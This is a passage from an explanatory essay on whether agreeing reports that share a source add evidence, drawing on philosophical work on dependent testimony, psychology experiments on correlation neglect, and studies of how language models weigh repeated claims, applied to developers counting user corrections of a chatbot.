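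Gunn and colleagues apply the model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments. Witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% or so of the time. If guilt starts at even odds and 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% likely. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

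They connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty of a capital crime. Such courts had 23 members, and in the line-up model with a 1% failure rate, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above one half. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the judges' duty to postpone the sentence in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favor.

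How quickly agreement becomes suspicious depends on the common cause. Gunn and colleagues point out that if 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability of a British origin would settle at 80% instead of 50%. Similarly, when users all repeat a usually reliable source, their agreement always remains some evidence that they are right.

Agreement is also normal when a question is easy. If users are each right 99.9% of the time, 30 independent users will all be right in about 97% of cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61%. If a panel splits less often than this, its members may share errors.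 They call the shortfall a "dissent deficit" and warn that easy questions and unequal accuracy can also produce one. It is therefore evidence of dependence only after an analyst has allowed for both.

None of these tests for unanimity works on a pool of corrections alone, because the users who stayed silent may have disagreed.

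## Does a belief taken from someone else add any support?

In the copying model, users either judge a question for themselves or adopt the shared source's verdict outright. Many people do something in between. Suppose a viral post says a chatbot's answer is wrong and the right answer is B, and three users repeat this to the chatbot. The first has only read the post. The second also looked through the poster's earlier claims and found them mostly true. The third looked up the official document the post cites and checked that it supports B.

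All three corrections are *dependent testimony*, meaning they rest wholly or partly on a report the developer has already counted, in this case the post. Philosophers have argued for over twenty years about whether such testimony adds any support.

### Copying an exam answer

According to a widely held principle, a belief that depends completely on someone else's adds no further support. Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, introduces the principle with an example. A student in a logic exam can't solve a problem and looks at the answers of three friends, Anna, Beth and Chad, who are about equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite. Other things being equal, the student should go with Beth and Chad. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, Beth and Chad's answer no longer seems better supported than Anna's.

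Philosophers on both sides of a dispute about disagreement defend the principle. Conciliationists think that people should revise their opinion when a reliable person with the same evidence disagrees. Their opponents think that anyone who judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion. Adam Elga, a conciliationist, wrote in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that another opinion should change ours only as far as we consider it independent of those we have already counted. He called this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly, an opponent of conciliationism, wrote in the same year that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

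*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, describes Kelly's view that a few people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than millions who don't. For instance, the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger today if its members had had twice as many children in recent decades.

### A guru and his followers

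Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, stated the principle mathematically. He asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree when the novice can't assess their arguments. The novice could count how many other experts agree with each. But suppose one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because the followers always agree with the guru, they are exactly as reliable as he is, and a method that gives weight to every reliable person would give weight to each of them.

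Call the guru X, a follower Y and the claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is

P(X and Y believe H | H true) ÷ P(X and Y believe H | H false)

By the rules of probability, this equals the product of two ratios:

- P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false), which is what the guru's belief is worth alone
- P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false), which is what the follower adds.

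If a guru believes H, a blind follower is certain to believe it too, whether or not H is true. The follower's likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 1, so the two beliefs together support H no more than the guru's belief alone.

Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds no support if he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. To add support, a follower must be more likely to agree with the guru's true claims than with his false ones. If the figures were 80% and 40%, for example, the follower's agreement would double the odds that the claim is true.

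Goldman describes two ways people can acquire this ability to discriminate. They can reach the belief without relying on the other person, as a second eyewitness or someone who runs a separate experiment does. Or they can listen to the other person's reasons and consider objections that the other person overlooked. In either case, they might have rejected the claim if it had been false.

A novice often doesn't know how a group of people came to agree. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, even if they never influence each other. Developers who don't know where users' corrections came from have the same reason not to assume that the corrections are independent.

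### Judging the forecaster instead of the weather

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea, but he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He says that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt, Goldman treats certain probabilities as fixed, although they can change as the novice learns more. Coady's example is a weather forecaster with many followers, who may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record trust her, the novice has more reason to believe her forecast.

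For example, suppose that half of all people who write posts like the viral one are careful and right 90% of the time, and the other half guess between A and B. If the developer can't tell which kind of poster wrote the viral post, it has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose that users who know nothing about the subject check the poster's record, and repeat 80% of careful posters' claims and 20% of guessers' claims.

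The user repeats this poster's claim with probability 59% if it is true, because the poster is then probably careful, and 30% if it is false, because the poster is then probably a guesser. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2, so the user's correction raises the total to about 4.6.

Goldman's formula gives this result unchanged. A user who checks only a careful poster's record would repeat the poster's claim just as readily if it were false, like a non-discriminating reflector. But the developer doesn't know whether the poster is careful, and the user's decision to repeat the claim is evidence about that. Once the developer has established that the poster is careful, the post has a ratio of 9 and the user's correction has a ratio of 1, so the correction adds no further support. Coady's objection is a good reason not to dismiss every uncritical follower, but Goldman's ratio is still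 the right way to decide which ones to count.

### Lackey's case against the principle

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that no notion of dependence makes the common principle true. She concentrated on *epistemic peers*, people who have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. Barnett suggests that a reason for this restriction is to separate how much people depend on others from how competent they are.

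Lackey first set aside cases where people depend only partly on a source. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who form the same belief after reading a new book. Each uses their own expertise to judge the book, so a novice has more reason to accept the belief when both experts hold it than when only one does. If the principle is true at all, it can apply only to people who depend completely on a source.

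Even these people may think about whether to trust the source. Lackey calls their dependence *autonomous* if they assess the source's reliability, stay alert to reasons for doubt and compare the claim with what they already believe. She considers these checks the minimum for a rational belief. People whose dependence is *non-autonomous* simply repeat what the source says.

If Chad copied Beth autonomously, his agreement adds some support for her answer. He may have double-checked it, which makes it more likely to be right than Anna's unchecked answer. Or he may have only considered whether Beth was good at logic. The student can't be sure how good Beth is, so Chad's trust in her is some evidence that her answer is right.

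Lackey agrees that if Chad merely repeated Beth's answer, his answer adds nothing. But in that case he would have copied her even if she had been hopeless at logic. That is irrational, so he isn't her peer, and a principle about peers doesn't apply to him. Lackey concludes that the dependent beliefs of peers do tend to add support. She also rejects the weaker claim that an opinion counts for less the more it depends on another.

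In his first reply, Barnett follows the philosopher David Christensen in distinguishing two kinds of peer. *Rationality peers* are equally likely to form rational beliefs about a subject, while *accuracy peers* are equally likely to form true ones. Two mathematics students might get the same marks even though one regularly makes two errors that cancel out. They would be accuracy peers but not rationality peers.

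When Chad copies Beth blindly, he must be exactly as accurate as she is, so they are accuracy peers. His answer still adds nothing, and here his incompetence can't explain why. This protects the principle for those, like Elga, who define peers by their accuracy, though Barnett acknowledges that it doesn't refute Lackey, who explicitly defines them by their rationality.

### Millions of people with one method

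Barnett's second reply describes a case in which nobody is irrational. Chicken sexers judge whether a chicken is male or female from superficial signs. Suppose Dawn goes by a chicken's head movements and millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence that their own method works, and nobody misapplies their method. When a chicken walks by, Dawn judges it to be female and the millions judge it to be male.

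Nobody misapplies the method, so the millions who go by the strut must all give the same verdict. An onlooker therefore learns only that two equally good methods disagree. Each method has a likelihood ratio of 9 for its own verdict, so the two cancel out, and the chicken is equally likely to be male or female. If the millions were independent, the chicken would almost certainly be male.

One could object that Dawn isn't a peer of the others because she has evidence for a different method. Barnett answers that everyone could know both methods and use different ones on this occasion. His argument also works without Dawn. An onlooker should be 90% confident whether one person or millions go by the strut and say "male".

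This is a strong counterexample to the idea that only thoughtless copying makes an extra opinion worthless. The people who go by the strut are rational and equally accurate, and they don't copy one another, because each might have discovered the method alone. The example also bears on Lackey's argument, because she considered some accounts of dependence that don't require one belief to cause another.

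The assumption that nobody misapplies the method matters, though. Suppose everyone misapplies it 10% of the time, independently, and then gets the opposite verdict. One person who says "male" gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, and two give about 8.1. The second person adds support because the first might have misapplied the method. But the ratio can't exceed 9 however many people agree, as with the users who all relied on one article that was right 90% of the time.

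### Could someone have predicted the agreement?

The extra chicken sexers are redundant because an onlooker who knows their method and hears one verdict can predict all the others. Barnett accordingly calls Chad's belief *completely dependent* on Beth's if an onlooker who doesn't yet know his conclusion could rationally be certain of it on learning hers. The two beliefs together then provide exactly as much support as Beth's alone.

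Whether one belief depends on another therefore varies with what the onlooker knows, and this gives Barnett an answer to Lackey's examples. If the student knows that Chad double-checks the answers he copies from Beth but never changes them, Chad's agreement is certain in advance and adds no support. If Chad instead has an even chance of finding and correcting any mistake, his agreement is no longer certain, so it does add support. Its likelihood ratio is 2, because he keeps all of Beth's right answers but, on average, only half of her wrong ones.

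If Chad considers only whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement supports her answer when the student doesn't know what he decided, because it shows that he probably thought well of her. But if the student already knows that Chad trusts Beth, Chad's agreement is predictable and adds nothing more. Barnett points out that if Chad were ill on the day of the exam and never wrote an answer, the student would have just as much reason to trust Beth. The support must therefore come from Chad's assessment of Beth, not from his repeating her answer.

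People can also depend on a group without depending completely on any one member. Suppose Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any one friend. But someone who already knows all three friends' answers learns nothing more from Dawn's.

Barnett recognizes that some opinions are worthless even though they aren't fully predictable. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. An onlooker can't be certain what Chad will write, and Chad is right more often than not. But someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Barnett explains this as a mixture of dependence and unreliability.

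Goldman's formula covers the case more simply. Chad is equally likely to agree with Beth whether she is right or wrong (five times in six), so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and he is a non-discriminating reflector. Someone's opinion is redundant if the onlooker is already certain what they will say, but it can also be redundant without that certainty. The more general test is whether, given everything the onlooker has already counted, the person is more likely to agree with a claim if it is true than if it is false.

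The order in which the onlooker learns the answers also matters. Someone who has seen only Chad's answer can still learn from Beth's, much as someone who has a photocopy can still learn from the original document. A developer who has counted a repost may also learn something from the original post.

Barnett's test applies to particular opinions rather than people. Suppose Beth writes her confidence beside each answer, and it is never above 90%. Chad copies the answers she is 90% sure of, along with her confidence, and works out the rest himself. When both are 90% confident, his opinion adds no support. When both are 80% confident, his opinion adds support because he solved the problem himself. By the same logic, if a user copies medical claims from a website but checks sums personally, that user's opinions about sums could be worth counting.

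### Agreement that is partly predictable

Most agreement between people falls somewhere between certain in advance and fully independent. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* uses jury theorems to estimate how much dependence harms a group's competence. It points out that neither side had estimated this in a debate over what disagreement among philosophers implies.

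In Barnett's exam example, how much support a second person adds depends on whether they answer independently. Suppose Beth and Chad are each right five times in six and the two possible answers start out equally likely. Beth's answer alone is 83% likely to be right. If Chad independently agrees, the probability that both are right is 25/36 and the probability that both are wrong is 1/36, so their shared answer is 96% likely to be right. If Chad always copies Beth, the answer is still 83% likely to be right.

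If Chad copies Beth half the time and otherwise works independently, the probability that she is right is about 89%. His agreement raises the odds from 5 to only about 7.9, whereas fully independent agreement would raise them to 25.

Knowing that one voter sometimes copies another can break a tied vote. Suppose Dawn and Eric know every answer, but each rolls a die and deliberately answers wrongly on a six. Like Beth and Chad, each is right five times in six, but Dawn and Eric's mistakes are independent. If they agree on one answer while Beth and Chad agree on the other, either both dice landed on six or Beth and Chad made the same mistake. The shared mistake is more likely, because Chad sometimes copies Beth. If he copies her half the time, Dawn and Eric's answer is about 76% likely to be right.

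Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose Beth and Chad are contrarians who are each right five times in six and disagree as often as that allows. They then agree on the right answer two thirds of the time and never agree on a wrong one. Barnett admits that this is unrealistic, but people with complementary skills could come close. If an accountant and a lawyer rarely make the same mistake about tax, their agreement could be stronger evidence than agreement between two independent people who are just as accurate.

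Repetition can also help when the source's reliability is in doubt. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe earlier work on whether to repeat a test with the same device or a different one. A different device usually gives more support, but a device that keeps giving the same result is less likely to be producing random noise. Similarly, a user who repeats a correction a week later probably wasn't pressing buttons at random.

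People may also agree because one has persuaded the other. Barnett says the value of such agreement depends on how likely the listener was to accept a good argument and how likely to accept a bad one. Chad's agreement with Beth adds little support if she is so charismatic that he would have believed her however bad her argument was, and more if he would have rejected a bad argument.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, uses a similar distinction to separate autonomy from statistical independence. An expert who accepts a claim after examining a colleague's reasons has judged autonomously, although the two experts' verdicts are now correlated. Correlation makes them agree more often, but the extra agreement may be on truths, as when users work through a proof together, or on falsehoods. Wright concludes that no purely formal proof can show that independent experts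 are more reliable, because that depends on how they reason.

### Weighing an opinion by how surprising it is

In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan considers people who report how confident they are instead of giving a yes or no. Three professional gamblers with equally good records each think the horse Judy's Lightning has an 80% chance of winning. Two of them go by how horses look on the morning of the race. The third uses a mathematical system based on historical data.

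If one of the gamblers who go by looks averaged the three opinions, she would remain 80% confident and ignore the support from a different method. A formula from Easwaran and colleagues (2016) can instead overstate the support. It multiplies odds as if the reports were conditionally independent, so two reports of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, combine to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. That could be reasonable when she hears from the mathematical gambler, but not when she hears from the other gambler who goes by looks.

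Easwaran and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested giving less weight to people whose opinions are correlated, but they also used the weights to represent competence. Mulligan objects that if someone who is 40% confident gives a weight of 2 to a better judge who is 70% confident, they end up 78% confident. That makes sense if the weight stands for two independent people, but it is odd if it stands for one person who is more competent.

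Mulligan instead recommends a formula published by Genest and Schervish in 1985. With one other person, it is

new confidence = own confidence + λ × (reported confidence − expected confidence)

Here λ is how much independent insight the other person has, and each additional person adds another term. The gambler expects the other gambler who goes by looks to say 80%, so hearing that doesn't change her confidence. She might expect the mathematical gambler to say 40%, since even a horse with a 30% chance is a heavy favorite. If she sets λ at 0.3 for that gambler, hearing 80% raises her confidence to 92% (0.8 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4)).

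If the other two gamblers shared a method with each other instead of with her, she would learn from one of them and set λ to 0 for the other. A surprising opinion also has no effect if λ is 0. For example, Chad's die will sometimes make him contradict Beth unexpectedly, but the die gives him no insight into logic.

The formula shows the role of dependence, but the value of 0.3 is only Mulligan's illustration, and a developer would have to estimate the corresponding figure for users. Mulligan also argues that perfect independence is very rare, since forecasters, for example, use the same radar data. But even a forecaster who works from exactly the same data as a colleague can add something by noticing that the colleague misread it.

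Judging how much support a belief adds becomes much harder when many people talk to one another. Pilditch and colleagues explain that two doctors may give the same diagnosis because they saw the same test results, had similar training or talked to each other. These causes can produce the same correlation but have different implications in new circumstances. Researchers can represent them in Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which probabilities depend on which. But Pilditch and colleagues argue that these diagrams, in their current form, can't represent communication in even a small social network.

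### Three users and one viral claim

None of these philosophers discusses users correcting a chatbot, but their views can be applied to the three users who repeated the viral post. The table shows what each user's correction adds once the developer has counted the post.

| View | Repeated it blindly | Checked the poster's record | Read the original document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga and Kelly | Nothing | Only what the check adds independently | Only what the reading adds independently |
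| Goldman | Nothing | Something, if the poster's reliability is in doubt | Something |
| Coady | Probably nothing | Something | Something |
| Lackey | Nothing | Something | Something |
| Barnett | Nothing | Something, unless the developer already knew the result of the check | Something, unless the user was certain to repeat the claim anyway |
| Mulligan | Nothing | Something, if the check gives new insight | Something |

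Lackey, Goldman and Barnett agree that the correction adds no support when the user blindly repeated the post, but they disagree about why. Lackey's reason is that the user was irrational, while Goldman and Barnett's is that the correction contains no new information. The developer should ignore the correction in either case.

The user who checked the poster's record is a harder case. Goldman says that wholly dependent opinions should never count more than once, which seems to exclude this user's correction and would contradict Coady and Lackey. But Goldman's formula lets the correction count when the developer is unsure about the poster. Barnett and Lackey both think the developer should become more confident, and differ mainly over whether to credit the user's agreement or the check behind it. This difference is largely one of wording, as long as the developer doesn't count both.

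The views differ more seriously about large numbers of users. Lackey thinks careful users add support however dependent they are. If so, it seems a thousand of them should be far more convincing than ten. By Goldman's and Barnett's reasoning, the thousand may be hardly more convincing than the ten.

To see why, take the same poster as before, who is equally likely to be careful or guessing. Suppose that readers of the document always confirm the post if it is right. If the post is wrong, there is a 10% chance that the document contains the same mistake, and then every reader confirms the post. If the document doesn't contain the mistake, each reader has a 50% chance of noticing the problem. Users check separately, and the developer would hear from anyone whose check went against the post. The table shows how much the users multiply the odds that the model is wrong, beyond the post's own contribution.

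| Users who repeat the claim | All repeated it blindly | All checked the poster's record | All read the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 10 |

Users who check the record can remove the developer's doubt about whether the poster is careful, but careful posters are still wrong 10% of the time. Users who read the document can catch the poster's mistakes, but not those in the document itself. In both cases, adding another 990 users to the first ten makes almost no difference.

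If the developer starts with a 5% probability that the model is wrong, the post alone raises it to about 11%. The probability stays there if a thousand users repeat the post without checking anything. It rises to about 32% if the thousand users check the poster's record, and to about 55% if they read the document instead. With a thousand users doing each, it rises to about 83%, because each group can detect a problem that the other would miss.

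## Do people and language models notice when reports share a source?

Corrections that users copied from one post without checking it should together count for no more than the post itself. A reviewer at an AI company who counts each one separately is treating reports that share a source as if they were independent, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. A language model that reads the corrections for the reviewer can make the same mistake. Experiments on whether people notice shared sources have given conflicting results, and so have three studies of language models from 2026.

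### One expert in four articles

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2018), in *Any consensus will do*, asked 240 American adults to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. There were three groups of 80:

- One group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article, each citing its own expert.
- Another read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article.
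- The third also read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert.

Participants then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100. Suppose that experts are independent and right 60% of the time, and that journalists only pass on what they hear. A careful reader might then consider the optimistic view about 77% likely if four experts were optimistic and one was pessimistic, but only 50% likely if there was one of each, however many articles quoted the optimist.

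The participants instead gave higher ratings than people who had read one article on each side, and the table shows by how much.

| Experiment | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | 8 points | 8 points |

In the first experiment, people didn't simply overlook the repeated name. After giving their ratings, they tried to pick the cited experts from a list of ten names, and each group did better than chance. When the researchers left out people who couldn't tell the cited names from the others, the effect of the single expert grew from 13 points to 16.

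Readers might reasonably assume that journalists check what an expert tells them, which would make four articles better evidence than one. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran the second experiment with 240 new participants and essays by students, who were unlikely to have checked anything. The single source was still as persuasive as four. Yousif and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought the students all chose the same source because it was the most convincing. If so, the students' choices would be some evidence about the source, like the choices of users who check a poster's record before repeating a claim.

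People may also have discounted the single source more than the averages suggest. The test statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way on the difference between four sources and one. In the second experiment, four sources raised ratings by only 8 points in total, so the experiment could have missed a substantial discount.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (2019) reports four experiments by the same psychologists. Participants were again as confident in a conclusion from one original source as in a conclusion from several independent ones, even immediately after saying that independent sources were more believable. A reviewer who knows that independent sources deserve more weight may therefore still fail to apply that principle.

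### Why other experiments disagree

Some experiments have found that people do notice when reports share a source. Connor Desai and colleagues ran two experiments with a mock social media feed that showed participants more and more claims supporting a conclusion. After a few claims, participants gave similar weight to a single repeated source and to several independent ones, but the independent sources became more influential as the number of claims grew. Four articles may have been too few for the difference to show.

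An earlier 2022 study from Connor Desai's group also found that people were more confident in a claim with several independent sources of evidence than in one with a single repeated source. Its participants read a series of articles on one topic, much as in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues, so the number of exposures may not fully explain the different results. Another possible explanation is that the articles about Japan named four experts but gave no reason to think they had worked separately. Economists who forecast the same economy usually rely on much the same data, and a reader who suspected this would see less difference between one expert and four.

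In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio tested a different situation, in which people see a claim several times among unrelated news. Across three experiments, 718 Americans read headlines and later rated how true they seemed. In the first experiment, 262 people saw 12 headlines three times in the same words, and 12 other stories three times, each time in a different outlet's words. They said how interesting each headline was, then rated how true these stories and 12 new ones seemed on a six-point scale.

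People rated the repeated stories as truer than the new ones, and changing the wording made little difference. In the second experiment, either one social media user shared a headline three times or three users shared it once each. The third experiment compared one user repeating the same words with several users sharing different versions. In both experiments, repetition again increased belief, and by a similar amount whether the posts came from one user or several.

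Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The leading explanation is that people process a familiar claim more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, the number of sources shouldn't matter, because one person can make a claim as familiar as three can. But in the second experiment, three people sharing an identical headline were presumably all passing on one article, so treating them like one person wasn't necessarily a mistake. The third experiment is a better test, because the different wordings came from different news outlets.

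Pillai and Fazio point out that people in earlier studies could compare adjacent reports, such as comments under one post. Their own participants had to remember who had shared a headline, interpret several sharers as a sign of agreement, and use that agreement when judging the headline. A reviewer who reads corrections over several weeks is in a similar position, and most users also don't say where they got their information.

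People can make the mistake even when they have complete information about the sources. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, showed this in an experiment that paid people for accurate estimates of an unknown number. Participants saw one computer's estimate and three reports, each the average of that estimate and a new one, and they knew how the reports were produced.

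Suppose the first estimate is 40 and the three new ones are all 10. The participant sees 40, 25, 25 and 25, which average 28.75. The four original estimates average 17.5. The figures differ because each 25 is the average of 40 and 10, so the first estimate is counted repeatedly. A participant can recover each 10 by doubling 25 and subtracting 40. Many participants still gave the shared estimate too much weight, while others corrected for it. Participants did much better when the researchers directed their attention to the original estimates, so the main difficulty was seeing what to calculate rather than doing the arithmetic.

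Together, the experiments suggest that people can discount reports that share a source but often don't unprompted. They are more likely to do so when there are many reports, when they can compare the reports directly, or when someone points them to the original evidence. None of the experiments tested professional reviewers, who might be more careful than people recruited online.

### What happens when a language model reads a claim twice

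Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave language models two tables from invented sources that disagreed about a detail of an invented person, place or organization, such as a person's nationality. When a government agency contradicted a social media user, the models generally favored the agency. The researchers then gave the social media claim more support in three ways and measured how much the probabilities of the models' answers shifted.

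| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| A second user posts an identical table | 34 points |
| The same user's table appears twice | 30 points |
| One table names two users as its source | 6 points |

A second copy of the table from the same user had almost as much effect as a copy from someone else. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. So the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. In both settings with a repeated table, all 13 models ended up favoring social media over the government agency.

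Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. The instruction weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the models' original preference for the more credible source.

The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. By 2026, all of them were far less capable than the best models. They also had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so a newer model that could compare the sources first might do better.

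Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found much less effect from repetition. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer from a software tool. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. In the repetition test, nine models saw the same false report one, two, four or eight times in a row. For each model, the researchers chose 300 problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong on its own.

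They measured how much the reports raised the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The table shows the average increase in the natural logarithm of these odds for five of the models. On this scale, the effects of independent reports should add up, so eight equally good reports would have eight times the effect of one.

| Model | 1 report | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
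| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

Eight copies had roughly the same effect as one. The clearest exception was Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, on which eight copies had about a quarter more effect. The models gave more weight to a second message when it differed from the first, such as a user's sentence after a tool report, but still less than if it had come alone.

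The models didn't count the tool eight times, but this shouldn't reassure developers much, because the first false report was already very persuasive. A value of 15 means that this one report multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about three million.

The repeated messages also came from a tool. With single messages, all nine models responded more strongly to a tool than to a user who gave the same value, so repeated objections from users might have a different effect. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, so they weren't near the frontier either.

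### Can both results be right?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, and different models can't be the whole reason, because both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Part of the explanation may be how the researchers measured the effect, since the same effect could look tiny in one study and large in the other. With the smaller Llama, a second copy of the false tool report raised the log-odds by 1.0, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That is negligible compared with the first report, which multiplied the odds by millions. But if a model starts at even odds, multiplying them by 2.7 raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 73%.

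This can't explain the result for the larger Llama, where a second copy slightly reduced the effect of the tool's report. The tasks may matter. In arithmetic, a model can work out an answer without the tool. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, so their models had only two conflicting tables to go on, and a third table could easily determine the answer. A user's correction might resemble either case, depending on how well the model knows the subject.

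### When a model recognizes a shared source

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, asked models whether they could tell that two reports had the same origin, which neither of the other studies did. They tested separately whether the answer affected the models' choices. They wrote 500 short scenarios in which observers make records and messengers pass them on. In one, a model must decide whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet.

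Each prompt stated which record a message came from. In 300 closely matched scenarios, the researchers first repeated a message, then had a second messenger deliver the repeat, and finally had the second messenger report a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from the share of scenarios in which a model chose the reported option.

| Model | Same message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
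|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |
| Grok 4.3 | −3 | +7 | +35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2 | +6 | +59 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7 | +8 | +20 |

The messengers passed on the records faithfully and added nothing, so only the separate record should matter. GPT-5.4 came closest to this. With Claude Opus 4.7, the first two changes together had as much effect as the separate record (27 points), although they added no evidence. GPT-6 Sol was less likely to choose an option when a message supporting it was repeated. This is also hard to justify, because an accurate copy isn't evidence against the original.

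When the study appeared in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol belonged to OpenAI's newest generation of models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had already released successors to the other three commercial models in the table. The study still tested models much closer to the frontier than the other two studies did. Its results don't show that newer models are consistently better at discounting repetition.

A model's sensitivity to shared sources also depends on what else it has to consider. In another test, Zhang and colleagues simultaneously varied whether messages shared a record, the quality of the evidence, and how often each observer had been right before. Separate records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1 point. GPT-6 Sol almost always followed the observer who had been right more often, so the other factors could have little effect on its choices.

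All six models in the table could identify where messages came from, correctly answering 97% to 100% of questions about the origin and quality of the evidence. Qwen3.8-27B got them all right, yet separate records changed its choices by less than half a point in the test that varied several things at once. Asking a model whether two corrections share a source is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will discount them.

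Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme gap of this kind with logic puzzles. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the same puzzles with those solutions given as suggestions. The participants in *The Illusion of Consensus* were inconsistent in a similar way, but these experiments don't suggest that people and models fail for the same reason.

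The scenarios don't measure accuracy, because the evidence conflicted and no answer was certainly correct. They also made the problem unusually easy by stating the origin of every message. A model reading real corrections would first have to infer which users had relied on the same source, often from nothing more than "that's wrong". It might also have to handle thousands of messages, whereas none of the three studies repeated a claim more than eight times.

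### When corrections become training data

The experiments on language models are most relevant when a developer puts many corrections into one prompt and asks a model what they show collectively. In an ordinary conversation, a model usually receives objections from only one user. If the developer trains on the corrections instead, the model may never process two of them in the same context.

Suppose 60 users reject an answer, 50 of them because of the same video. In a simple form of training, each conversation is a separate example with equal influence on the model. The video then accounts for five sixths of the influence, although it is only one source. The examples don't mention the video, so the model isn't told that the 50 complaints share a source. GPT-5.4 could tell a copied report from a separate one because the prompt identified the record each came from, so its success doesn't show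 what it would learn from 50 unlabeled complaints.

Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to respond less to repetition, but their examples placed the repeated tables together in one prompt. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of corrections. One copy's corrections would all come from users who had relied on a single source, and the other's from users who had checked the answer independently. If the corrections were worded the same, both copies would receive the same training data and should learn the same thing.

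A model may also share a source with the users who correct it, since it learned from many of the websites they read. Kawada and Kellis found that models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer if it was the mistake they most often made themselves. Llama-3.1-8B adopted that mistake in 94% of trials, compared with 47% for similar wrong answers. The figures for Gemma-4-31B were 65% and 7%.

It can be reasonable to accept a suggestion more readily if it already seemed plausible. But if a user and a model both learned a misconception from the same web pages, the user's correction isn't independent evidence, and even a single correction can lead the model to count one source twice.

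## How can shared sources be found and discounted in a pool of corrections?

A developer who suspects that many corrections come from one source has to work out which corrections share it and how much weight to give them as a group. Few users say where they got their answer, so the developer usually has to rely on indirect clues.

### Grouping by citation, wording and timing

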